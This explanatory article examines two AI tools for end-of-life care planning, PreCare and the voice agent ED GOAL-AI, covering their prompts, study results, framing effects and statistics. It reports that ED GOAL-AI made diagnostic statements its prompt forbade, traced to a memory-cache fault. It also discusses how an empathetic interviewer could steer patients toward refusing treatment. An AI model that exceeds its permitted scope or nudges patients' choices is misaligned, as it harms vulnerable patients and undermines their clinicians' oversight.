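PreCare's passages came from public hospital material that four physicians had checked. The physicians also reviewed 33 frequently asked questions, which the site shows next to its explanations, most important first.

Even if the database has been checked, the answers can be wrong, because the search may retrieve the wrong passage or the model may misreport the right one. If no passage fits, the model can still answer from its training, and Hsu and colleagues relied on the model's general medical knowledge for some questions.

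An answer can also mislead even when it matches its passage. Suppose Mr Novak asks, "If my heart stopped, could they start it again?", and the database holds an accurate survival figure for hospital patients in general. His chances are probably worse because his heart is already failing, so the assistant would mislead him by repeating the figure. If it adjusted the figure for him, it would be making a prognosis that no physician has checked.

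### "Reflection rather than diagnosis"

The interviewer and the question-answering assistant both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the interviewer used the latest version as of summer 2024. Hsu and colleagues preferred a general-purpose model to those built for medical tasks because they wanted good conversation as well as medical expertise, "especially given the chatbot's role in facilitating reflection rather than diagnosis".

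GPT-4o is a sensible choice for an interviewer, whose main job is to ask a good next question. A model trained to solve clinical cases might start diagnosing Mr Novak as soon as he mentions his breathing. But GPT-4o can diagnose too, so choosing it does not by itself keep the interviewer from doing so.

The researchers also set the interviewer's temperature to 0.6. Temperature controls how strongly the program favours more probable fragments of text when it picks the next one. If one fragment is r times as probable as another at a temperature of 1, it is r^(1/T) times as probable at a temperature of T. If only two fragments are possible, probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1 become 91% and 9% at 0.6, and a 1% probability drops to about 0.05%.

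A lower temperature therefore makes rare slips into diagnosis rarer, but it makes a diagnosis more likely when that is already the most likely continuation, as it may be after "Breathlessness like this is usually".

### The interviewer's rules

The instructions begin with the task of helping the user think about questions that explore their values at the end of life. The program adds some sample questions and the goal of the user's current page, such as imagining situations in which they could not care for themselves.

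If the goal concerns the end of life, the assistant can ask about a specific end-of-life scenario only "after at least 2 rounds of discussion." PreCare's indirect questioning follows what the researchers saw social workers do.

Every reply must respond to what the user has written and show empathy. This makes the exchange feel like a conversation, and one participant said that "encouragement and affirmation" kept them going. But an empathetic reply can also favor one choice over another. If a user types "no machines" and gets the kind reply "It takes courage to see that so clearly," they learn that refusing machines earns praise.

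The assistant's only rule about medical content is "Do not make medical recommendations to the user." A reply can perform six tasks, from explaining terms to recommending treatment, and this rule clearly forbids only the last. The assistant could attribute Mr Novak's breathlessness to his heart and hint that he has months to live without breaking any rule, as long as it did not tell him what to do about it.

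A reply can be up to five sentences and 200 words long. This prevents lectures but does little to keep the assistant within its scope, since three sentences are enough to diagnose a user, predict their death and discourage them from going to hospital.

The assistant must ask one question at a time, and must not repeat a question or ask for information the user has already given. These modest rules are probably good, because people asked four questions at once tend to answer the easiest.

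The researchers added the final rule, a scoring step, after an early user complained during testing that the assistant rarely followed up on what the user had written. This step rates each answer for relevance (whether it addresses the question), appropriateness (whether it is concise and unambiguous) and content (whether the user shows deep consideration). If an answer scores badly, the assistant can ask a follow-up question.

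The instructions list "descriptive or emotional words" as one sign of good content, but they are an unreliable sign of whether someone has thought about their answer. A retired nurse who spent thirty years looking after people on ventilators might type "No tubes, ever" and get a low score, while someone who had never considered the matter could get a high one with a flowery paragraph.

### Two ways to reach the same question

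Suppose Mr Novak's daughter persuades him to try a site like this, and he reaches the page about what he fears when he is ill. An assistant that follows the rules might start by asking what a good day looks like. He types that he sits in his daughter's garden and the neighbours stop to talk. "It sounds as if the company matters as much as the garden," it replies. "What would spoil a day like that for you?" He answers that not knowing who anybody was would spoil it.

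After these two rounds, the assistant can ask its main question: "Losing that would take away what you enjoy most. If you could no longer recognise people, and you needed a machine to breathe, what would you want your doctors to know?" He writes that they should let him go.

An assistant without the two-round rule could open by asking, "If you could no longer recognise people, would you want a breathing machine?", and the user might type "No".

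Both conversations end in a refusal. The direct one takes ten seconds and gives an answer that fits on a form. The indirect one also brings out a reason, which his daughter can apply to situations the form doesn't cover.

But in the indirect conversation, the assistant also found out what he dreads most and built its question around it, so accepting the breathing machine would have meant accepting what he had just described as unbearable. A fairer assistant would also ask about needing the machine for only a week, since someone in that situation may recover and know their family perfectly well.

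### What experienced doctors do

Palliative care doctors often approach the subject of death gradually. For *Engaging Terminally Ill Patients in End of Life Talk*, Pino, Parry and colleagues (2016) recorded 37 consultations at one English hospice and analysed the 14 in which the talk turned to deterioration and death. The three doctors most often reached the subject by asking patients to say more about something already mentioned. One patient had attacks of pain and panic. When his brother described them, the doctor asked the patient what went through his mind at those times. He talked about his cough. The doctor then asked what he thought was going to happen, and he said he thought, "this is it now".

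The doctors suggested a worry about the future only after patients had passed up several chances to raise one. A patient could answer an open question by talking about back pain, which let them avoid the subject without refusing to discuss it. One man did this repeatedly, then said he didn't want to talk about the future, and the doctor accepted that.

PreCare copies the order of these conversations, but it uses the number of rounds to decide when to bring up specific scenarios, whereas the hospice doctors judged by what the patient had just said. If Mr Novak's first message is "I don't want anyone pumping my chest", the assistant is still supposed to hold off from specific scenarios, though he has just raised one.

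The scoring step can also err the other way. If he answers a question about dying with a remark about football, he may be politely declining, but his answer gets a low mark for relevance, which can trigger another question. Each page has a button for skipping ahead, but one participant was reluctant to use it: "I feel bad not responding when the website has already answered me". People can feel obliged to be polite even to a program, and someone might answer a question about death for that reason.

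The best guide to how directly to speak to someone is *Communicating with patients and families about illness progression and end of life* (Ekberg, Parry and colleagues, 2021), which reviews 26 studies of recorded conversations. It advises clinicians to speak indirectly to people who speak indirectly, but "without increasing ambiguity or concealing fateful outcomes". By that standard, the two-round rule needs an exception for users who speak plainly.

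The review also describes ways to raise the subject with someone who is reluctant to discuss it. A hypothetical question lets people consider a situation without agreeing that it will happen to them, and a general remark ("when people are very ill...") lets them decide whether it applies to them. A language model can easily do either.

This research describes skilled practice better than it shows that the practice works. It doesn't compare patients whose doctors were indirect with patients whose doctors were blunt. All the studies in the review took place in English-speaking countries, so their findings may not apply well to Taiwan. Hospice patients also know roughly why they are there, so a gentle approach is less likely to mislead them.

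### Asking permission, and being plain

A doctor can also raise the subject openly and explain why. In *Initiating decision-making conversations in palliative care*, doctors began conversations about decisions that involved impending death either by exploring what patients understood about their disease or by giving a reason for raising a difficult subject. A chatbot could also be open about what it plans to ask: "Later on I'd like to ask what you would want if you were too ill to speak. Shall we start there, or with something easier?"

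This takes almost no effort and lets the user set the pace. It would also have suited the participant who preferred the plain website because it showed all the questions at once. Hsu and colleagues plan to tell users the goal of each discussion and may add a progress bar. The planning conversations in ACTION distressed about one patient in seven, so it seems a chatbot should at least warn users what is coming.

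Some patients want more frankness than this. In *The message hurts, but it would be worse if nothing was said* (Pohl, Liljeroos and Jaarsma, 2025), a physician in Sweden visited ten people with end-stage heart failure at home, most of them with a relative present. On one visit she talked about the terminal phase of the illness, and on a later one she explained that death could come soon. Most said this was painful to hear, but they would not have wanted her to keep it from them. Practical planning often began only after these conversations.

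There were exceptions. One man's partner wished the doctor had told her alone in the kitchen. Another patient had already heard his prognosis every day from a cardiologist on the ward and called it "too much information". All the participants had agreed to join a study about such discussions, so they were probably readier for them than most people. Also, only a clinician could give the news that helped them plan, so PreCare can be frank about the subject of the conversation but not about how long someone has left.

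Indirectness becomes evasion when it leaves people less clear about the decision they face. If Mr Novak says he wants to be "comfortable", and the assistant records that without asking about a breathing tube, a doctor may later read it as a refusal he never made. Answering his plain question with another gentle one is also evasive, and being indirect with a user who hints at suicide could be dangerous. Doctors have a similar problem. Ekberg and colleagues report that when a doctor hints that a treatment has run its course and then describes what can still be done, the conversation tends to stay on active treatment.

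PreCare's reviewer is instructed to begin by asking directly whether, at the end of life, the user would prefer to live as long as possible or to focus on comfort.

### Twenty-four volunteers

In the usability study, 12 people worked through PreCare on their own, taking 40 minutes on average. They then filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. PreCare averaged 80.6, compared with 68.2 for websites generally. Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.2, so with 12 people the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 91. The site is probably pleasant to use, though three people thought the process was a little too long.

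Users opened an average of 15 of the 33 frequently asked questions, and five of the 12 users typed questions of their own. In both this study and the second, a physician checked the transcripts for inaccurate or biased answers and never had to send a correction. That is encouraging, but finding no errors among 24 people is still compatible with up to 12% of users receiving one.

In the second study, 12 other people, aged 26 to 73, each discussed three of the website's six values topics with its assistants and three without them. Half of the participants started with the assistants. This within-subjects design suits a small study because people serve as their own comparison, so differences between talkative and quiet people cancel out.

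Participants wrote an average of 358 words with the assistants and 88 without them. Eleven of the 12 preferred the version with assistants overall. A majority of similar people would probably prefer it too, though the true share could be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%.

The fourfold rise in words is harder to interpret because the interviewer asks follow-up questions and the plain site does not. If the interviewer asks four questions for every one on the plain site, people who give answers of the same length will write four times as much, whether or not they think any harder.

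Hsu and colleagues also report that the assistants "significantly improved" exploration of values, knowledge and confidence in decisions. Participants rated which version they preferred on each of these points, using a ten-point scale, but were not tested on what they had learned. They also knew which version was new, and people often respond favorably when a tool's developers ask about it.

### Those who reflected less

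Some participants reported the opposite of what the designers intended. One said the assistant made them want to reply quickly, which left less time to think, and that the site without assistants allowed more "internal dialogue and reflection". Another felt stuck when the follow-up questions became hard to answer, and also strongly preferred the site without assistants.

A third lost confidence, because the assistants "made me realize that I didn't fully understand my options". Hsu and colleagues treat this as a reason to make the assistants more empathetic, but this loss of confidence may be the study's most useful result. People who do not understand their options should have doubts, and a tool that raised everyone's confidence whether or not they understood would be dangerous. A better measure is whether people are confident when they have reason to be, which would require checking what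 they know.

There is also reason to doubt that deeper reflection leads to better decisions about life support. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* (Rubin, Buehler and colleagues, 2019) randomised 199 seriously ill hospital patients to decide by instinct or by careful thought. The first group had to answer at once while holding a five-digit number in their heads. The second had to wait at least a minute and then explain their answers. Their choices about specific treatments hardly differed. For example, 42% of the instinctive group and 44% of the careful group would accept a feeding tube, and 59% and 60% would accept a breathing tube. But when asked how intensively doctors should treat them overall, 45% of the careful group wanted a low-intensity approach, compared with 30% of the instinctive group.

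There was also no evidence that careful thought made the choices fit people's values better. Among patients who said that needing constant care would be as bad as death or worse, 32% of the careful group (8 people) and 10% of the instinctive group (2 people) still accepted a tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck) that would leave them needing such care. With so few people, the difference between the groups could be chance.

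A one-minute pause is much shorter than 40 minutes with PreCare, and more than half of these patients had already made a living will or discussed their wishes repeatedly. Both groups also received the same facts, so the study did not test the effect of new information, which PreCare provides. Rubin and colleagues' results therefore cast more doubt on the interviewer than on the question-answering assistant.

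PreCare's studies leave larger questions open. Of the 24 participants, 22 had a university degree, and the researchers left studying people close to death for future work. If a conversation like this seriously upset one person in 20, a group of 12 would have a 54% chance of including no such case. Nobody checked whether participants held to their decisions a month later. Some users said PreCare's summary of the conversation could show their families the reasons for their decisions. This would be easy to test by asking relatives to guess a person's choices with and without the summary.

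### From all treatments to none

One participant in the comparison learned from PreCare that cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the emergency attempt to restart a stopped heart, fails more often than it succeeds. The participant refused all treatments and said they would probably have accepted them all without the assistants.

The participant had held a false belief about CPR, a checked source corrected it, and the decision changed, which could be the system working as it should. But the decision covered every treatment in a Taiwanese advance decision, including ventilators, blood products, antibiotics for severe infections and feeding tubes, and the success rate of CPR is little help in deciding about those. A careful reviewer would have stopped then and asked about antibiotics.

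The wording matters too. Suppose CPR saves 20 patients in 100. "It fails four times out of five" and "one in five people live who would otherwise have died" are both accurate, but the first makes CPR sound futile and the second makes it sound worth trying. Psychologists call this framing. Neither sentence describes the life someone would return to if CPR succeeded, which the participant most needed to know because an advance decision applies in conditions such as permanent coma and severe dementia.

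A participant in the usability study praised PreCare for something closer to advice, a "relevant recommendation of options based on my values". That description may be quite accurate, since Hsu and colleagues describe the reviewer as comparing options according to the user's needs and "providing recommendations sourced from the database". Still, the participant may have used the word loosely, and another user called the language "gentle and neutral". The clinic teams also work from patients' values, and one physician said it was impossible to offer effective guidance without knowing them. A good doctor may make the same kind of suggestion, but would also have examined the patient.

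The care-planning professionals insisted that PreCare favour no option, and physicians and social workers reviewed its material for neutrality. But the two changes of mind that Hsu and colleagues recount, the silent patient's and this participant's, both go from accepting all treatments to refusing them. One of the social workers worried that poorer patients who accept everything may overlook the cost of long-term care. No one is quoted worrying about patients who refuse too much. Two stories cannot establish a bias, but people who watch for only one kind of mistake may well build a tool that corrects only that kind.

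### Forms with a box already ticked

Small features of a form can have a large effect on these choices. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) gave real advance directives to 132 people with incurable lung disease or chest cancers. One version had comfort-oriented care already ticked, another had life extension ticked, and a third had nothing ticked. All three offered the same options. A ticked choice was a default, meaning that it took effect unless the patient crossed it out and chose another.

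| Version of the form | Chose comfort as the goal | Refused a feeding tube | Refused CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort already ticked | 77% | 54% | 42% |
| Nothing ticked | 61% | 45% | 32% |
| Life extension already ticked | 43% | 26% | 20% |

These figures are rough because they cover only the 94 patients who returned usable forms, about 30 per version. When the researchers telephoned patients to explain the experiment and offer a chance to make changes, only two reconsidered, and neither altered a treatment choice. Halpern and colleagues conclude that many patients may have no deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care.

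If that is right, a values interview partly creates the wishes it records, and the way the questions are presented affects the answers. Still, people had some preferences beforehand, since 43% of those whose form had life extension already ticked crossed it out and chose comfort.

The effect seen in Americans also appears in Chinese patients with advanced cancer. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports that 66% of these patients chose life extension when the form had that option already ticked, compared with 37% when it did not.

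Telling people about the default only partly reduces its effect. *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this with hypothetical directives that university alumni and newspaper readers filled in online. Among people told about the ticked boxes only afterwards, those with the comfort default chose comfort for specific treatments 47% of the time, compared with 30% for those with the life-extension default. A warning beforehand narrowed the gap from 17 points to about 10. A chatbot that said "the way I put this may influence you" would be more honest, but it would probably still influence people.

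It is less clear that any of this changes the care people receive. *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) describes a larger trial with 515 seriously ill patients. The default again changed their choices: 64% chose comfort when that box was already ticked, 50% when no box was, and 38% when the life-extension box was. But the groups did not differ in quality of life, place of death, hospital admissions or costs. One explanation is that directives have little effect on treatment, as critics of advance care planning would expect.

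Another possible explanation is that too few directives differed. Nearly half of the patients never returned a valid form, and among all patients in the analysis, the share choosing comfort ranged only from 22% to 34% across the groups. Even if choosing comfort spared a patient ten days in hospital, the two groups furthest apart would differ by little more than one day on average, which the trial could easily miss.

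PreCare has no boxes ticked in advance, but the order and choice of topics may still influence people's answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that people tend to choose the option they see first, and the reviewer's opening question puts living as long as possible before comfort. The frequently asked questions also come in a set order, and they cover the discomfort of life-sustaining treatment and the chance of regaining consciousness. The reviewer must also discuss medical expenses and the burden on carers, which will mostly count against long treatment. These influences favour different choices, and nobody has measured which is stronger.

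### Leaving facts out also steers

It was still better for PreCare to mention CPR than to leave it out, because the participant would otherwise have accepted it, along with everything else, because of a false belief. Saying nothing also steers people toward treatment, since hospitals generally try to keep people alive unless somebody has asked them not to. Halpern and colleagues similarly argue that defaults on forms are hard to avoid, so designers should think about the effects of the ones they choose.

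Influence is unavoidable, so a fact can change someone's mind without being advice. A reply clearly becomes advice when it states a conclusion for the user, as in "given how much you value independence, you may prefer to refuse". It comes close to advice when the program selects or words facts so that only one conclusion seems reasonable, even if each fact is true and a physician has checked it.

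A designer can guard against this by stating each important figure both ways, and by asking about each treatment separately when one fact appears to have settled them all. Hsu and colleagues are training a model on transcripts of an experienced planning physician to make PreCare more empathetic. This needs particular care because the model could learn the physician's way of steering people as well as the physician's warmth.

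Designers could also measure the steering directly by randomly giving users one of two equally accurate versions of the same material, with the order of the options reversed or the survival rates restated as death rates. If the groups choose differently, the presentation is influencing them in a way the facts do not justify. Designers would need about 130 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 61% to 77%, the shift that the ticked comfort box produced.

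## A voice agent at the emergency bedside: ED GOAL-AI

Rahman and colleagues tested their voice assistant, ED GOAL-AI, directly with hospital patients, whereas Hsu and colleagues tested PreCare on volunteers who could take as long as they liked. ED GOAL-AI spends about five minutes asking an older person in the emergency department what matters most to them, so that a doctor who later has to decide about a breathing tube can take their answers into account.

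The software is a third attempt to find time for a conversation called ED GOAL, which doctors and then nurses had already tried. *Emergency department-based, nurse-initiated, serious illness conversation intervention for older adults* (Prachanukool, Block and colleagues, 2022) reports that emergency clinicians, mostly physicians, first held the conversation with 23 patients. Most (82%) found it acceptable, but other work kept interrupting the physicians, so specially trained nurses took over.

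Training existing staff is the obvious alternative, but it achieved little at one hospital. *Effect of a multi-component palliative care intervention on goals of care discussions* covers 153 critically ill emergency patients. About half were seen before staff received workshops, reminders and feedback, and the rest afterwards. Before the training, 38% had a conversation about the goals of their care, compared with 40% after it. Yet 46 of the 60 conversations that took place led to some change, for instance in the care plan or in whether staff would attempt resuscitation.

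### What emergency clinicians asked for

Before the bedside study, several members of the team interviewed nine emergency physicians and two emergency nurses from American teaching hospitals about how they manage these conversations and where AI might help. *Balancing Efficiency and Empathy* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports the interviews, which lasted 30 to 60 minutes each. Timothy Bickmore, who built the Boston coach, was one of the researchers.

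The clinicians had trouble with all four stages they described: working out who needs the conversation, preparing for it, holding it and writing it down. A patient's resuscitation status is easy to find in the record, but the reasons behind it may be in any of several kinds of note. One physician had a patient whose notes prioritized pain relief but whose official status was to intubate and resuscitate. Another described being alone with a dying patient at three in the morning: "I want to hit this panic button and say I need help." A third physician said that a full conversation can take 45 to 90 minutes and that emergency departments don't have that much time.

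Clinicians wanted software that would search the record for them, suggest questions on a screen they could ignore, and draft notes that recorded the patient's reasons as well as the decision. Some also wanted feedback afterwards. They worried that patients would find a doctor prompted by a computer insincere. One nurse feared that a passing mention of chest pain would cause the software to trigger needless tests.

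Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI should stay in the background of these conversations, and that its role may not be to act as an autonomous agent while a clinician is talking to a patient. But ED GOAL-AI is much closer to an autonomous agent than a background tool, since the patient talks to it without the doctor taking part. The interviews therefore give it only indirect support. They do show that many patients arrive without ever having thought about the subject, which ED GOAL-AI might help with. Some of them wait 10 to 15 hours, and spending five minutes of that time with the agent could give the doctor a starting point. However, they often wait in crowded rooms or noisy hallways, and they would need as much privacy to talk about dying with a tablet as with a doctor.

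Nobody interviewed patients or families for this study. Only two of the clinicians had used even automatic transcription in these conversations, so most of the clinicians' comments about AI were predictions.

### From speech to reply

Suppose Mr Novak is stable, waiting for a bed, and agrees to try the tablet. When he speaks, one program detects where his speech begins and ends, and Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, turns the recording into text. A language model generates a reply from that text and the conversation so far. A speech program called Kokoro then reads the reply aloud, with no face on the screen, and an on-site database stores the exchange. The team slowed the voice by 10% and made the system wait longer when a patient pauses.

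He can say whatever he likes, which the Boston coach's menus did not allow, but an error at one step carries over to the next. If Whisper drops the "don't" from "I don't want a tube", the language model responds to the opposite of what he said, and the database stores the error.

The language model is a version of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Rahman and colleagues ran it locally to avoid sending conversations about dying to an outside company. But a model that fits on local equipment is far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and smaller models tend to follow instructions less reliably.

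They also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) with a method called QLoRA. This stores each of the model's original numbers in 4 bits, so that 7 billion of them take up about 3.5 gigabytes instead of the usual 14. Training leaves these numbers unchanged and adjusts a small set of extra ones. For example, if one of the model's tables, W, is 4,000 × 4,000, it has 16 million entries. QLoRA adds two thin tables, B (4,000 × 16) and A (16 × 4,000), and the model uses W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A have only 128,000 entries, less than 1% of the number in W, so the training needs much less computing power.

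The team trained the model on 500 synthetic conversations, which they generated from transcripts of real ones and had clinical researchers check. The conversations included examples of moving through the questions in order, acknowledging an answer, asking for clarification and responding to distress. Training on such examples makes similar replies more probable, but what Qwen had already learned about heart failure was still in W.

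### Five questions and a ban

The agent works through five questions, which the team adapted from a standard seven-item guide and from earlier versions of ED GOAL:

1. What is a good day like for you?
2. What do you understand about your medical problems?
3. What matters most to you about your future medical care?
4. Does your family, or anyone else close to you, know what treatment you would accept if you became sicker?
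5. What would be most important if time were short?

The agent asks each question, acknowledges the answer and moves on, with up to two follow-ups if the answer is vague or very brief. A conversation could include as many as 15 questions, but the median was six, so a typical patient needed about one follow-up. The easy opening resembles PreCare's indirect questioning, though the agent asks about the patient's illness by the second question.

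The prompt describes the agent as a compassionate facilitator and forbids statements about prognosis, diagnosis or treatment. If a patient asks a medical question, the agent should acknowledge it and refer it to the clinicians. This ban is much wider than PreCare's, which only required the interviewer to avoid medical recommendations.

It has a drawback even when it works perfectly. Mr Novak might answer the second question with "The water tablets will fix my heart." The emergency clinicians in the interviews said they first find out what the patient understands and clear up any confusion before asking about wishes. The agent can only acknowledge his answer, which may sound like agreement. Passing his exact words to a doctor would help, because the doctor could correct him and ask again.

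No program in the system checked a reply before the patient heard it, so enforcing the rules depended on the prompt, the training and the people in the room. Research staff stayed with each patient and could step in, but they did not steer the conversation. A physician trained in these conversations was available for anyone who became upset. A hospital that left patients alone with the tablet would be using the system in a way that nobody has tested.

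### Fifty-five patients

All 55 participants in this single-arm study talked to the agent. Their mean age was 74, and 89% were White. Twenty qualified because of serious illness, including some with milder disease and a recent hospital stay. The other 35 qualified because they were at least 70. The results therefore come largely from older emergency patients in general, who may find these questions easier than people with a few months to live would.

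Forty-nine participants (89%) completed the conversation, which took an average of 4.5 minutes. Fifty-two (94.5%) rated it completely respectful, and 46 found it acceptable. Fewer, 36 (65.5%), gave the top rating for ease of conversation. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the subject may have been hard to talk about, however good the interface was.

These are good results for a feasibility study, which mainly tests whether patients can and will use a system. As in the PreCare studies, though, volunteers were rating the system for the team that built it. A polite agent can also get top ratings for respectfulness without collecting any information a doctor could use.

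### Feeling heard

Participants also rated how well they felt heard and understood about what mattered in their care, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their doctors averaged 4.49 and the agent 4.25. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.129), and the abstract describes the agent's ratings as "comparable to clinicians".

The p-value means if patients really felt equally heard by both, a gap at least this big would appear by chance about 13% of the time. That is too often to rule out chance, but it does not show the two are equal, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

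The range of differences that would fit the data is more informative. If the p-value came from an ordinary paired t-test, the gap of 0.24 points was about 1.54 standard errors, so one standard error was about 0.16. The 95% interval then runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.55, which means the agent might be slightly ahead of the doctors or more than half a point behind them.

To show that the agent is about as good as the doctors, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a shortfall they could accept, then rule out anything larger. If they chose 0.3 points, this study would fail, because the interval reaches 0.55. A study with about 120 patients would have an 80% chance of passing if the agent and the doctors were equally good.

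A patient's usual doctor is also easy to match on this question. In the nurse-led trial, Ouchi and colleagues asked the 70 patients who had the conversation a similar question, and 76% felt completely heard by the study nurse, compared with 43% for their own doctor. Like the agent, the nurse had just spent several minutes asking about this subject, yet the agent scored slightly below patients' doctors. The two studies had different patients, so this is only a hint, but it suggests that the agent should be compared with a trained nurse.

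### A diagnosis nobody asked for

Six conversations ended early. One patient asked to stop, and clinical care interrupted another. The other four had technical faults. The agent got stuck repeating a question in two, the audio failed in one, and in another the agent made diagnostic statements, which its prompt prohibited. Smit Desai, one of the senior researchers, called the diagnostic response "not very nice" in the Northeastern Global News article *This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care* and said the team had to end the conversation. The paper does not quote the response, so outsiders can't judge how alarming or accurate it was.

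All four technical faults occurred in the first 23 conversations. Rahman and colleagues traced them to how the system managed the language model's key-value cache, its short-term memory of the conversation.

To write each new fragment of text, the model works out how much attention to give every earlier fragment. It turns each earlier fragment i into two lists of numbers, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and makes another list, the query q, for the position it is about to fill. The weight on fragment i is

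exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

where d is the length of a key. The model adds up the values in proportion to these weights and uses the result to choose what comes next. The keys and values of earlier fragments stay the same as the conversation grows, so the program stores them in the cache to avoid calculating them again for every new fragment.

If the cache loses the entries for a question the agent has already asked, the model has no record of it and may well ask again. The designers' instructions are also part of the text, so if their entries go missing, the model writes as if it had never been told not to diagnose. This would explain how a single fault produced both the repeated questions and the diagnosis, though Rahman and colleagues don't specify which entries went wrong. It is harder to see how the same fault would silence the audio, unless the cache used up the machine's memory.

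After the team revised the cache management, the remaining conversations had no technical faults. However, a language model can break a rule even when its memory works perfectly.

### Why call it a boundary violation

Rahman and colleagues argue that failures like this one are best understood as boundary violations rather than general performance errors. Suppose the agent correctly tells Mr Novak that his heart failure is getting worse. The statement would pass a test of medical accuracy, but it fails by the team's standard because he has heard serious news from a program that was supposed to be asking about his garden, has not examined him and can't answer his next question.

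The setting adds to the harm. He is on a hospital trolley, talking to a tablet that a member of the research team handed him with his doctor's permission. He has good reason to think the hospital endorses what the tablet tells him, so he would give it much more weight than a stranger's guess on the internet.

Someone who favours a wider role for AI could reply that this standard penalises useful information, and that a system able to diagnose accurately should be allowed to. That may be true of a system that has his test results and has passed trials as a diagnostic tool. But ED GOAL-AI had only five minutes of conversation with him, so any accurate diagnosis would have been partly luck.

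But counting violations would not show whether the agent defers too slowly. If the patient says during the conversation that his chest has started to hurt, somebody has to fetch the doctor. In this study, the research staff were close enough to call for help.

### "I completely understand"

In several early conversations, seriously ill patients became tearful and the agent replied with phrases such as "I completely understand". The staff noticed because clinicians learn to avoid such phrases. VitalTalk, which trains clinicians in these conversations, advises them in its guide *NURSE statements for articulating empathy* to "stop short of suggesting you understand everything (you don't)". NURSE stands for naming the emotion, understanding, respecting, supporting and exploring. I.M. Matters' *What to say when sharing serious news* (2023) suggests replacing "I understand what you're going through"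 with "This helps me understand …", on the grounds that no physician completely understands another person's suffering.

Real doctors are less careful. *Characteristics of Physician Empathetic Statements During Pediatric Intensive Care Conferences* analyses 68 meetings between physicians and the families of children in intensive care, and includes a doctor's "I completely understand" among its examples of empathy. It focuses mainly on what physicians said next. They made 364 empathetic statements and "buried" 140 of them (38%), leaving families little chance to respond. They nearly always did this by going straight on to medical talk, and occasionally by asking a closed question.

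This is awkward for ED GOAL-AI, which normally acknowledges an answer and then moves to the next question. If Mr Novak cries while describing a good day, even a perfectly worded acknowledgement will do little for him if the agent then immediately asks about his medical problems.

Clinicians often learn to say "I can only imagine" instead, and the UCSF Hospital Handbook's *Communication Strategies* gives "I can only imagine how challenging this must be" as an example. This is hardly more honest coming from a program, since it implies that the program can imagine. "That sounds very hard. Take as long as you need" makes no such claim, and has no drawback if the agent then waits. The handbook also notes that silence is often the most effective initial response.

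To choose silence, though, the agent has to detect that someone is crying. Its language model works from a transcript, so unless Whisper transcribes the sobs, the model may receive only "I just want to be home" and answer as if the patient had said it cheerfully. Rahman and colleagues recommend training on more real transcripts and on established ways of responding to emotion. This would improve the wording of the agent's replies, but the model still couldn't detect crying that the transcript leaves out. The system would need some way to use the sound of the voice, or a person in the room would need a button to stop it.

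### How rare is one in fifty-five?

One hallucination in 55 conversations is a rate of 1.8%, but the true rate could be far lower or several times higher. The usual way to find the limits is to ask which rates would make the result very surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no more than one hallucination in 55 conversations is

(1 − p)^55 + 55p(1 − p)^54.

The chance of seeing at most one hallucination in 55 conversations falls to 2.5% when p is about 9.7%, which is the upper limit. The lower limit is about 0.05%, where the chance of seeing at least one, 1 − (1 − p)^55, is 2.5%. The 95% interval therefore runs from about one conversation in 2,000 to nearly one in ten.

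Even after the repair, the system's record is compatible with a hallucination rate of up to about 9%. Suppose the team made the repair right after the 23rd conversation, and the remaining 32 had no technical problems. If the true rate is p, the chance of 32 clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)^32, which stays above 5% until p reaches 8.9%.

The clean run is some evidence that the repair made the system more reliable, but almost none that it prevented diagnoses. If the repair had made no difference, the chance of all four technical faults falling among the first 23 of the 55 conversations would be only about 2.6%. But there was just one hallucination, and it had a 42% chance (23 in 55) of falling in that group anyway. The team's explanation of the fault is a better reason to think the repair helped stop the agent from diagnosing.

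To support a claim that violations happen in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, researchers would need 2,995 conversations without a violation, the smallest n for which (0.999)^n is less than 5%. Dividing three by the rate, known as the "rule of three", gives an approximation.

| To claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
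| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A single violation raises the number of conversations needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 to about 4,740. The conversations must also resemble those the agent will have in use, and a substantial change to the model or prompt weakens any claim based on earlier conversations. Simulated patients would allow many conversations to be run cheaply and would help find faults, but they can't establish how often those faults happen with real people, who mumble, cry and change the subject.

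Someone also has to notice each violation. Staff at the bedside would be unlikely to miss an outright diagnosis, but they might miss a remark like "many people at your stage prefer to be comfortable", which contains a prognosis and a recommendation. If reviewers catch only 80% of violations, the number of clean conversations needed rises from 2,995 to about 3,740.

A limit of 1 violation in 1,000 conversations seems reasonable even for a five-minute chat, given how many patients the agent could talk to. The hospitals in the nurse-led trial together receive about 187,000 emergency visits a year. If a tenth of those visits included a conversation with the agent, a violation rate of 1.8% would mean about 340 violations a year, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 19.

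### The nurses' trial

Ouchi and colleagues ran the nurse-led trial in three Boston emergency departments between March 2022 and July 2024. They screened 3,227 patients and enrolled 141 seriously ill people aged 50 or over, most of whom had cancer. They randomly assigned 70 to the nurse's conversation and 71 to usual care. The researchers who collected the results did not know which group a patient was in.

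The nurses did much more than ask five questions. Prachanukool and colleagues report that the nurses' training included an hour of teaching and four hours of practice with actors. Each conversation took about 15 minutes, usually by video, and began with a motivational interview, a style of questioning that helps people find their own reasons to act. The nurse then discussed the patient's values, recorded them, shared them with the patient's regular doctors if the patient agreed, and provided a handout to encourage further conversations. Where possible, the team booked a follow-up appointment. A senior nurse with palliative care certification reviewed every enrolment and coached the nurses.

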